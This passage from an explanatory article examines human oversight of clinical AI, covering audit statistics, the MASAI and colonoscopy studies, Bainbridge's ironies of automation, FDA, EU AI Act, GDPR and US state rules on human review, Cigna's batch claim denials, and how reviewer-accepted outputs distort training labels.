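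Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many escalations the physicians considered overly cautious. In the example, this could spare physicians 87 reviews. But if the new setting also let through one more unsafe renewal, twice as many unsafe renewals would be sent to pharmacies. The company would notice the saved time immediately but might not notice the extra error for months. The state's policy office says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

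### What an audit can find

Suppose an AI gets 1 output in 1,000 seriously wrong, and a hospital audits 300 outputs chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The chance that the audit contains at least one serious error is therefore

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

About three in four audits would include no serious errors. The hospital would have to audit about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

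Auditors may also miss a serious error that is in their sample. If they recognise only 60% of the serious errors they look at, the chance that an audit of 300 finds one falls to about 16%.

The error rate can be quite high even when an audit finds no errors. If auditors check *n* outputs, find no errors and would have recognised any, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 300 outputs, that limit is 1%, ten times the rate in the example. For the 250 renewals that a drug group needs in Utah's first phase, it is 1.2%.

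If the 300 outputs are a tenth of what the AI produces in a month, it makes about 36 serious errors a year, and the audits will include three or four of them. The audits help the patients affected by the rest only if somebody asks what went wrong and searches the records for similar cases. For example, an auditor who finds that the AI renewed a drug despite a new kidney problem can look up every patient who takes that drug and has had a recent kidney test.

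Accounts differ on how many decisions will be reviewed in the second phase in Utah. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If 1 decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a review of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of including at least one such error, while a review of 100 has a chance of less than 10%.

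Auditors are more likely to find serious errors if they sample outputs that carry a higher risk of error. If half of the serious errors are in the tenth of outputs with the lowest confidence scores, an audit of 300 outputs from that tenth has a 78% chance of including at least one. But auditors can't estimate the AI's overall error rate from such a sample, and they would miss every error in the outputs with higher scores. A hospital could audit some cases chosen at random and others chosen for their risk.

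### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial is a borderline case of this arrangement, since a radiologist read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to the usual two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images from higher-scoring examinations.

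A human was in the loop for the reading, because a radiologist looked at every woman's images before she got a result. But the program, not a human, decided which women got a second reader, by applying a rule the researchers had set in advance. Someone who asked only whether a doctor had read the mammogram would correctly be told yes, but would not learn that the AI had decided whether to assign a second reader.

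The allocation reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44%, with 61,248 in the AI group compared with 109,692 in the group with two readers. Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found more cancers, and slightly fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds (interval cancers), so its sensitivity was higher, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without AI.

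The researchers set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher than with ordinary screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not establish that AI reduces these cancers. Some of the extra cancers that screening found may also have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman. Even so, this is by far the strongest evidence for any of the five systems, because the trial was large and compared the whole arrangement with ordinary practice.

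The study can't show what a second reader would have caught. The AI group had both the marks on the images and the new allocation of readers, so extra cancers found with the marks may have offset those that single readers missed. A screening service could find out by sending a random sample of the lower-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist. If the second radiologist found a cancer that the first had missed, the service could recall the patient at once, which would help her more than an audit done months later.

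### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervision assumes that the supervisor could do the job if the AI failed. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains why this assumption may not hold. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate the work because they consider human operators unreliable. The designers still rely on those operators to do the tasks they couldn't automate, which are usually the hard ones, and to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

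People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An auditor who reads 300 normal chest X-rays, with perhaps one serious mistake or none among them, has this kind of task. If the machine weighs more information, more quickly, than a person can, the operator also can't follow its reasoning step by step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

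Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without practice. An operator who was an expert before automation may be a beginner again when they have to take over. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which later generations will lack. A physician who has renewed thousands of prescriptions can probably spot an odd one in an audit, but it is less clear how a physician would learn to do so if an AI had handled the routine renewals since before she qualified.

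Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, having them practice on a simulator. A hospital with an autonomous X-ray tool could follow this advice by sending radiologists some of the X-rays the tool had classified as normal, without telling them about the classification. Their readings could also be used to audit the tool.

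Hardian Health, by contrast, argues that if AI erodes clinicians' skills, manufacturers can't keep relying on clinicians as a safeguard and should gather enough evidence for clinicians to rely on the tools directly. Clinicians would then no longer have to check every output. But the hospital would still need skilled people to audit the tool and handle the cases it passes on, and those people would have had less practice than before.

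### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes clinical skill comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as she works. Her usual performance measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

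*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist used AI. In their main comparison, the researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

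| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after the tool arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after the tool arrived | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) suggests a possible reason. Endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when software marked the growths, and someone who gets used to waiting for a mark may search less thoroughly when there is none.

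But nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to use AI or work without it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. The third row of the table gives another reason for doubt, because even with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. The AI may have only partly made up for their lost skill, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been more rushed.

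The endoscopists also knew when the AI was off. They may have kept their skill at searching but made less effort on days without it. That would be a problem of habit or motivation, and it might disappear if the hospital removed the tool for good. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would continue or reverse.

At the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, by contrast, clinical officers triggered fewer red alerts as the first study went on, so the work they did before seeing any advice seems to have improved. Their tool explained what was wrong after the officer had made her own decision, whereas the Polish tool highlighted the growth while the endoscopist was still looking. This may be why one group learned and the other apparently did not, though the tasks and the people were also very different. The later randomised trial at Penda compared officers with and without the tool, so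 it can't show how well officers work after the tool is taken away.

To settle the question, researchers would have to assign some endoscopists to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without AI on similar patients. Meanwhile, a hospital can keep a few sessions unaided and record their detection rate. For comparison, it needs the rate from before it introduced AI, which it can't measure afterward.

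## Which human role each law and guideline requires

Hospitals can decide how to measure their reviewers or keep their supervisors in practice, but the law sets part of the human's role. Some laws require a person to act before a decision takes effect. Others require only that a person be able to intervene, or that the software show a professional enough information to check its output.

### Software that a professional can check

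In the United States, the FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and developers often need its permission before they can sell such software. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a program has to meet four criteria to qualify:

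1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

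The fourth criterion describes an output reviewer, a professional who looks at the reasons for a recommendation before acting on it. It concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible and places no duty on the professional, so a program can meet it even if many doctors accept the recommendations without looking at the reasons. The FDA also expects the professional to be the final decider, because it reads the third criterion as excluding software meant to replace or direct her judgement.

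The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing patient information, such as a test result. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses practice guidelines to list treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It qualifies partly because the choice is not urgent and the professional should have the time and training to understand the guidelines.

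The FDA considers automation bias worse in urgent situations, so it does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions able to meet the fourth criterion. This limit is sensible, but urgency is only one reason a doctor may be short of time. A decision about cholesterol tablets can wait a week, but a doctor with 25 patients to see that day may still have only seconds to look at the recommendation.

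Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA's 2022 guidance had drawn criticism. The agency replaced it on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A corrected version followed on January 29, and in September the FDA still listed the January guidance as final.

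One change concerns programs that recommend a single course of action. The FDA still holds that a program giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The program is still legally a device, and the FDA could later decide to enforce them.

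The examples show how fine the distinctions are. A program that recommends one antibiotic on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics falls under the lenient policy. So does a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If that program also analysed the scan, the FDA would still regulate it. The policy can also cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

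According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA also removed most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, but added urgency and the degree of automation to its discussion of the fourth. Developers of such software therefore still face regulation, but now more because the professional may not have a real chance to review the recommendation.

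### What a named reviewer is worth to a developer

These rules give developers a strong reason to put a professional between the software and the patient. For example, a program that suggests arthritis treatments to patients is a device. If the company instead offers the same suggestions to doctors as a ranked list and explains their basis, the program may not be a device, and the company would then avoid the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements for devices.

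In the National Law Review, the law firm Katten recommends that developers who want to stay outside device regulation invest in labelling and a transparent interface that support independent clinical judgement. This could help patients, because reviewers catch more errors when they have something to compare an output with. But the evidence a program shows for its output can also mislead reviewers. In the CORA experiment, physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the program's wrong one.

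The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users understand the software, but it does not require anyone to show how many wrong recommendations users catch. Suppose the arthritis program ranks an unsuitable drug first for 50 of 1,000 patients, and doctors notice a third of these errors, roughly the share that doctors caught in Biro's experiment with faulty drafts. About 33 patients would then get an unsuitable drug. The program could still meet all four criteria, because the doctors had the means to notice all 50 errors.

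The exemption therefore removes the regulator's check on the ground that a clinician can check the software herself. She may then be the only outsider who examines the tool, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues feared, and a patient may also sue her.

The first criterion makes the result odder still, because software that reads scans remains a device however carefully a radiologist checks its output against the scan. Yet a program that reasons from a written record can avoid regulation, although checking its diagnosis may take much the same reasoning as making one. Ease of checking therefore cannot be a reason to keep regulating image software. There are good reasons to do so, since the FDA has regulated it for many years and a missed tumour can be fatal.

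### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

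- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

The last two abilities are switches. Both a radiologist who reads every AI report and a supervisor who watches a system that acts by itself could have these abilities. An annotator whose work ended before the launch could not fill the role, because the oversight has to take place while the system is in use.

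Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it in only one case, when the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Medical results need no such confirmation, so a hospital could let an AI clear chest X-rays without a radiologist and still satisfy Article 14, provided that trained people could monitor the system, reverse its results and stop it.

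However, the power to reverse an output may come too late for the patient, for example when insulin has already been injected. Article 14 requires measures suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not list dose limits or required approval, but a provider could reasonably conclude from a risk assessment that insulin software needs one of them.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

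It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the duty concerning automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. A manufacturer can add an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but it doesn't decide how many reports the radiologist has to read in an hour. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could be read to include enough time, though the Act sets no minimum.

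Being aware of the bias is also weak protection against it. The faulty suggestions in the randomised trial misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. A provider could meet the duty to make overseers aware of the bias without making them any better at resisting it.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law in effect since 2018, protects people whose data others use. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

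The exceptions are narrower in medicine. A decision based on health data is allowed only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law, and both cases require suitable safeguards for the person's rights.

Article 22 provides for a human role before or after the decision. A person who takes part beforehand can keep the decision from being "solely" automated, in which case the article does not apply. If the decision is fully automated and relies on consent or a contract, the affected person must at least be able to obtain human intervention afterwards, give her own view and contest the result. But the patient has to ask for that intervention, and she is unlikely to do so if she doesn't know that software cleared her scan.

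Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A token gesture, such as signing whatever the computer produces, is not enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled out a related workaround in a case about credit. The German company SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

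The CJEU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly to include calculating a score. A program had produced the score by itself, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore counted as a decision in its own right, because the lender drew "strongly" on it.

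The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. SCHUFA could refuse to explain its calculation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The judgment did not settle whether the scoring was lawful. Michalsons notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to consider whether German law provided an exception.

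The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could matter in health care. Suppose a company scores how much patients are likely to benefit from a rehabilitation clinic. The clinic turns away 98% of patients with a low score, and a doctor signs each refusal. Under the court's reasoning, the company's score might itself be the decision, and the doctor's signature would then not take it outside Article 22.

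But the figure of 98 in 100 does not show whether the doctors rely on the score. They may have followed it without checking, or examined every patient and mostly agreed with it. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". To show that its doctors decide, a clinic would need records of what they looked at and why they refused, especially when they agreed with the software.

Article 22 of the GDPR depends mainly on the human's part in reaching a decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on whether an overseer can understand and control the system. An arrangement can therefore satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14. For example, a doctor might study each case and have real authority over every triage result, but use software whose provider never explained its limits or gave her a way to stop it. Her decisions would not be solely automated, but the software would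 not meet Article 14.

The reverse can happen with an autonomous eye test. A clinic may have a well-trained team that monitors the results and can overturn any of them or turn the test off, which would meet much of what Article 14 requires. But if no person looks at a result before the patient gets it, the result is still solely automated, and it probably affects her significantly if it determines whether she sees a specialist. The clinic would then need her explicit consent or a law that allows the test.

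### Who may refuse to pay for care

US health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and software can speed up these reviews. State senator Josh Becker proposed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), or SB 1120, to keep physicians in charge of them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill in September 2024.

Under SB 1120, an AI, algorithm or other software tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances.

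The clinician acts as a gate only for refusals. The insurer's other staff may approve a request, and the wording doesn't stop them from using software to do so quickly. This asymmetry makes sense if the main danger is that a patient goes without care she needs. It would do less to stop an AI from approving an unnecessary operation, although the patient's own doctor would have to agree to perform it.

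The human here is the final decider about payment. The patient can still have the treatment if somebody else pays, but for an expensive drug, refusing payment may amount to refusing treatment. The decider has usually never met the patient, so her independent grounds have to come from the file, which is why the law specifies what she must consider.

California also requires insurers to supervise the tool. They must periodically review its performance and open it to inspection by the regulator. The tool may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. When an insurer refuses or changes a request, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This makes a named person accountable and lets a doctor who disagrees dispute the decision with them directly.

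The law normally gives an insurer at most five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. It sets no minimum time for the review, so a regulator who suspects that nobody read the file has to find other evidence.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, signed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, similarly requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a denial that rests on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That last condition comes closer than California's to addressing whether the reviewer thought for herself. It also covers recommendations from colleagues, which is reasonable because physicians also follow wrong advice from human experts.

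### A signature every 1.2 seconds

When a doctor's signature is required to refuse a claim, the doctor can sign without reading the claim. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes how the insurer used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the system set the claim aside for refusal. A company doctor signed off on the refusals in batches.

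Insurance rules in many states already required a doctor to review claims before an insurer rejected them on medical grounds. According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with about 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

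Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for paying doctors faster, which matched codes without using AI and applied to routine, low-cost services. It also said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after the patient had received the service.

This reply is partly fair. A doctor may not need five minutes to see that a code doesn't match, and refusing a payment is less dangerous than refusing an operation. But the patient may get the bill, and she may avoid the test next time. The reply also doesn't answer the main complaint, which is that doctors signed batches of refusals without opening the files, even where the rules required a doctor's review. If the list was good enough to decide these claims, Cigna could have argued for a rule that let software refuse them.

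The approval step worked as designed, since no refusal went out until a doctor had signed it. As Baum and Laux argue, this kind of approval is not oversight. The practice was detectable only from the timing, because a log of signatures would have looked complete.

Two of Cigna's arguments would be weak under the later SB 1120. The law covers any algorithm or software tool, so it would apply whether or not PxDx counted as AI, and it also covers reviews done after treatment. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) confirms that insurers can't avoid the law by having a contractor do the work. For refusals based on medical necessity, 1.2 seconds is plainly too short to consider a patient's history, but thirty seconds would be harder to judge. A regulator could compare review times with file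 lengths, or ask a second physician to decide a sample of the refused cases without seeing the first decision.

### Guidance without legal force

Health organisations have also set out what they expect of the human, usually in broader terms than the laws. The first principle in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021), by the World Health Organization (WHO), is protecting autonomy, under which humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. This describes a final decider, but so generally that it could mean a doctor who decides each patient's treatment or a ministry that decides which systems hospitals may use.

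The WHO was more specific about supervision, recommending a "human warranty" in which patients and clinicians evaluate an AI during both development and use. People supervise at points before and after the algorithm runs, and they should be able to detect and correct anything that goes wrong. An advantage is that supervision doesn't depend on one clinician at one moment, though the WHO let governments and hospitals decide how many cases anyone should examine.

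The American Medical Association (AMA) paid more attention to timing in its 2023 principles, which call for human intervention at specified points in clinical decisions that an AI influences. The greater the potential harm, the earlier in the patient's care a physician should apply her own judgement. For a drafted appointment reminder, a quick check before it is sent might be enough. For a cancer treatment, the physician should be involved while the options are still open, because she can do little with a finished plan except accept or reject it. The AMA thus moves the physician from output reviewer towards final decider as the stakes rise.

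This rule is better than requiring a signature everywhere, because it puts the physician's limited time where it matters most. Somebody must still decide how harmful each use could be. Early involvement also does not guarantee a good check, since a physician who chooses a treatment at the start may miss a wrong dose that the software enters at the end.

In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The commission asked for evidence on how regulators, companies, health organisations and individuals should share responsibility. This matters because a rule that covers only the clinician leaves open what everyone else must do to make her role possible. The commission is an adviser, so it can't require any human role itself.

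### The requirements compared

Regulators can relax some of these requirements for a trial, as Utah did for its prescription pilot. The table gives the usual position.

| Text | Human role | Gate or switch | Test of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act, fourth criterion, with FDA guidance | Output reviewer who also decides on care | A gate is assumed, but no duty to review | Whether the software is meant to let her check its basis; no required catch rate |
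| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Supervisor or output reviewer | Switch; a gate only for remote biometric identification | Whether she can understand, monitor, override and stop the system; no numerical standard |
| GDPR, Article 22, before the decision | Final decider | Gate, unless an exception allows a solely automated decision | Whether her involvement is meaningful; a score that largely settles the result may itself be the decision |
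| GDPR, Article 22, after an automated decision | Person who reconsiders the case | Switch, at the patient's request | Whether the patient can obtain intervention, give her view and contest the result |
| California SB 1120 | Final decider about payment | Gate for refusals, delays and changes | Whether a competent clinician considered the individual case; no minimum time |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Final decider about payment | Gate for refusals | Whether the medical director used independent judgement |
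| WHO guidance (2021) | Final decider and supervisor | Both possible | Evaluation by clinicians and patients during development and use |
| AMA principles (2023) | Output reviewer or final decider, depending on the risk | Gate at specified points | Whether the physician comes in early enough for the possible harm |

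## What goes wrong when the roles are confused or combined

These laws and guidelines call for people who act at different times and with different powers, but a manufacturer or a research paper can describe any of them as a human in the loop. Readers may then assume that one person provides protection that only someone in another role could provide. Four such mistakes are easy to make.

### "Experts labelled the data, so patients are protected"

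Suppose a woman needs surgery for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in her aorta. An AI measures the neck, the stretch of healthy vessel above the bulge where the graft has to seal. The manufacturer advertises that vascular specialists outlined every training scan. Pasquetti and colleagues point out that such datasets often consist mostly of men's scans. Women may have smaller aortas and need different margins for the device, so a model trained mainly on men's scans may be less reliable for her. The review raises this as a concern but reports no measured gap. Expert labelling would not close any such gap, because even perfect outlines would not add the missing women's scans.

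An overall test score can hide lower accuracy in one group. If the AI measures the neck correctly in 95% of men and 75% of women, and the test set contains 900 men and 100 women, the manufacturer can report an overall accuracy of 93%.

Annotators also can't label what the images don't show. After the operation, blood may leak around the graft, and doctors often need images taken some time after the contrast injection to see the leak. If the developers trained the model only on images taken sooner after the injection, even excellent annotators may have had no visible leak to mark. A person protects this patient by measuring the neck on her own scan before choosing the graft.

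### "A clinician signs, so errors are caught"

*The doctor's blind spot*, by mlib, reports that about 95% of AI-drafted notes were free of significant errors in a pilot at UC Davis, a university health system in California. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day gets, on average, one draft a day with a significant error.

Suppose a patient mentions that he has gone back to taking a blood thinner, and the AI draft of his visit note leaves it out. His doctor signs the note at the end of the day along with a dozen others. A week later, a surgical team reads the note and plans an operation without stopping the drug. If the note had been labeled "unchecked AI draft", the team might have asked him what he was taking. The signature made the omission more dangerous because the team assumed someone had already checked the note for errors.

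Doctors miss many errors in drafts even in experiments, where they have fewer distractions. *Beyond Automation* (an article on medical responsibility) argues that a process with a human in the loop may remain "substantively machine-led" if clinicians lack the time, authority, training and information to challenge the output. It concludes that regulators should not assign responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end.

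### "A clinician may override, so the clinician decides"

Suppose an early-warning system ranks 60 hospital patients overnight by their risk of deteriorating and puts the top 6 up for review. The doctor on duty may reorder the list as she likes. She examines the 6, moves one of them down, and moves up a patient a nurse is worried about. To use her authority over the other 54 as fully, she would have to examine them too, and the ranking was meant to spare her that work.

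EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The doctor on duty has that authority, but for most of her patients, the program's ranking determined whether they got her attention.

Critics of the label can also blur the difference between approving and overriding. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (BMJ, 2026) write that the FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. This overstates the EU's position, because Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires only a power to intervene. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals, is closer to the text when it tells them to appoint qualified people with the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. Even that power would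 be of limited use to the doctor on duty, because switching the system off would remove the warnings for all 60 patients, and she is unlikely to do that over a disagreement about one.

### "A trial tested one human role, so another is safe"

In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial's good results therefore do not show that a screening service can let the program clear the least suspicious mammograms without any radiologist.

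Suppose the program gives its lowest scores to 60,000 of 100,000 women, and 30 of those 60,000 have a cancer that a radiologist could see. If a single reader finds 18 of them, the trial's results include those 18. A service that removed the reader could still cite the trial, even though it would give the all-clear to all 60,000 women, including those 18.

Adding a human can also make a trial's result no longer applicable. The main trial of the autonomous eye test for people with diabetes measured the software alone. If a clinic then lets a family doctor cancel referrals she considers unnecessary, some patients the software correctly referred may never see a specialist. The clinic would need to test the doctor and the software together.

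Poursoltan and colleagues match the kind of evidence to how the AI is used. When a model runs silently, a hospital can measure its accuracy for local patients but not whether using it improves their care. When staff review its output before acting, the hospital has to compare the whole workflow with ordinary care, ideally in a randomised trial. If the AI acts first, the hospital must also test its escalations and the later audits. Good results under one arrangement may justify testing the next, but Poursoltan and colleagues stress that more automation isn't always the goal and that human review may remain the right choice for many uses.

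### When accepted outputs become labels

A different problem arises when one person actually has two roles. A doctor who corrects AI-drafted notes is an output reviewer. If the developer later treats her final versions as the right answers, she is also an annotator, perhaps without knowing it. Pasquetti and colleagues see this reuse as a way to overcome the shortage of expert labels. It is cheap, and it is sensible as long as the reviewer catches the errors.

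Suppose the AI gets 5% of its notes wrong and the reviewer never spoils a correct one. The developer estimates the AI's error rate by counting how often the final note differs in substance from the draft. If *e* is the true error rate and *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, the developer will observe an error rate of *e* × *c*. For 1,000 notes, this gives:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors corrected | Errors stored as "correct" answers | Error rate the AI appears to have |
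|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 3% |
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 1.5% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 0% |

When an AI's errors are counted by how often reviewers correct it, less attentive reviewers make it look more accurate. If a hospital's reviewers become tired or complacent over the year, the measured error rate could fall by half, and the hospital could mistake this for an improvement in the software. If the developer compares hospitals, the AI will seem to perform worst at the one with the most careful doctors.

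The stored errors can also make a worse model win a comparison. Suppose the reviewer caught 60% of the old model's 50 errors in 1,000 cases, leaving 20 wrong answers in the stored data. The developer tests a new model on the same cases, and it makes none of those 50 errors but makes 25 others. Measured against the stored answers, the new model has 45 errors, because the 20 cases where it is right and the stored answer is wrong are added to its 25 real errors. The old model has only 30, because its 20 uncaught errors match the stored answers, even though it actually made twice as many errors as the new model.

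### Measurements of the effect

The closest measurements come from machine-produced labels that no person corrected. They correspond to the last row of the table because a reviewer who accepts every answer without reading it leaves the machine's answers as the labels.

*False Confidence* (2026) tested a program that outlines the bones of the neck, using a dataset in which experts drew some outlines and another program drew the rest. It measured overlap with the Dice score, which is 1 if two outlines match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. On 76 test images, the program scored about 0.89 against the experts' outlines and about 0.97 against the machine's. Both programs had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so their outlines resembled each other more than either resembled the truth. A developer who had only the machine's outlines would have overestimated the program's accuracy.

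The machine labels also distorted a check on whether the program worked equally well for different groups of patients. The gap between groups disappeared on a common measure of fairness. But the scores now varied so little from image to image that very small differences became statistically significant, and 11 tests suggested a difference by age. The paper attributes the age effect to the images themselves, not to unfair treatment by the program.

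In other cases, faulty labels make a gap look larger than it is. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls the general problem, in which flawed reference labels distort the measured difference in a model's performance between groups, the "biased ruler" effect. In its data, age explained only about 1% of the variation in the quality of the machine labels. A model trained on them still became more biased, even though its training set was balanced by age.

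Retraining a model partly on its own labels can make a bias grow even as accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) trained an image classifier over 90 rounds, expanding the training set from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures. The model labelled some of the new pictures itself. Accuracy rose by 2.4% when it labelled half of them and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%. But the model also answered "dog" more and more often, and this bias grew faster when it supplied more of the labels. These were everyday pictures, so the figures can't be applied to medicine, but they show why a hospital can't treat rising accuracy as proof that its labels are sound.

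None of these experiments varied how carefully a clinician reviewed the output. Beger's *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* describes a scenario in which junior radiologists learn from AI-annotated cases, senior ones lose practice, and the AI trains on the readings that both groups confirm. Each step looks like an improvement, but in the end nobody can check the AI independently. The scenario is plausible but hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is in working departments.

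### How to keep the labels clean

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend having experts settle cases where the human reviewer and the AI disagree, because the reviewer is sometimes wrong. This would remove errors the reviewer had introduced but not AI errors she had missed, because she and the AI agree on those.

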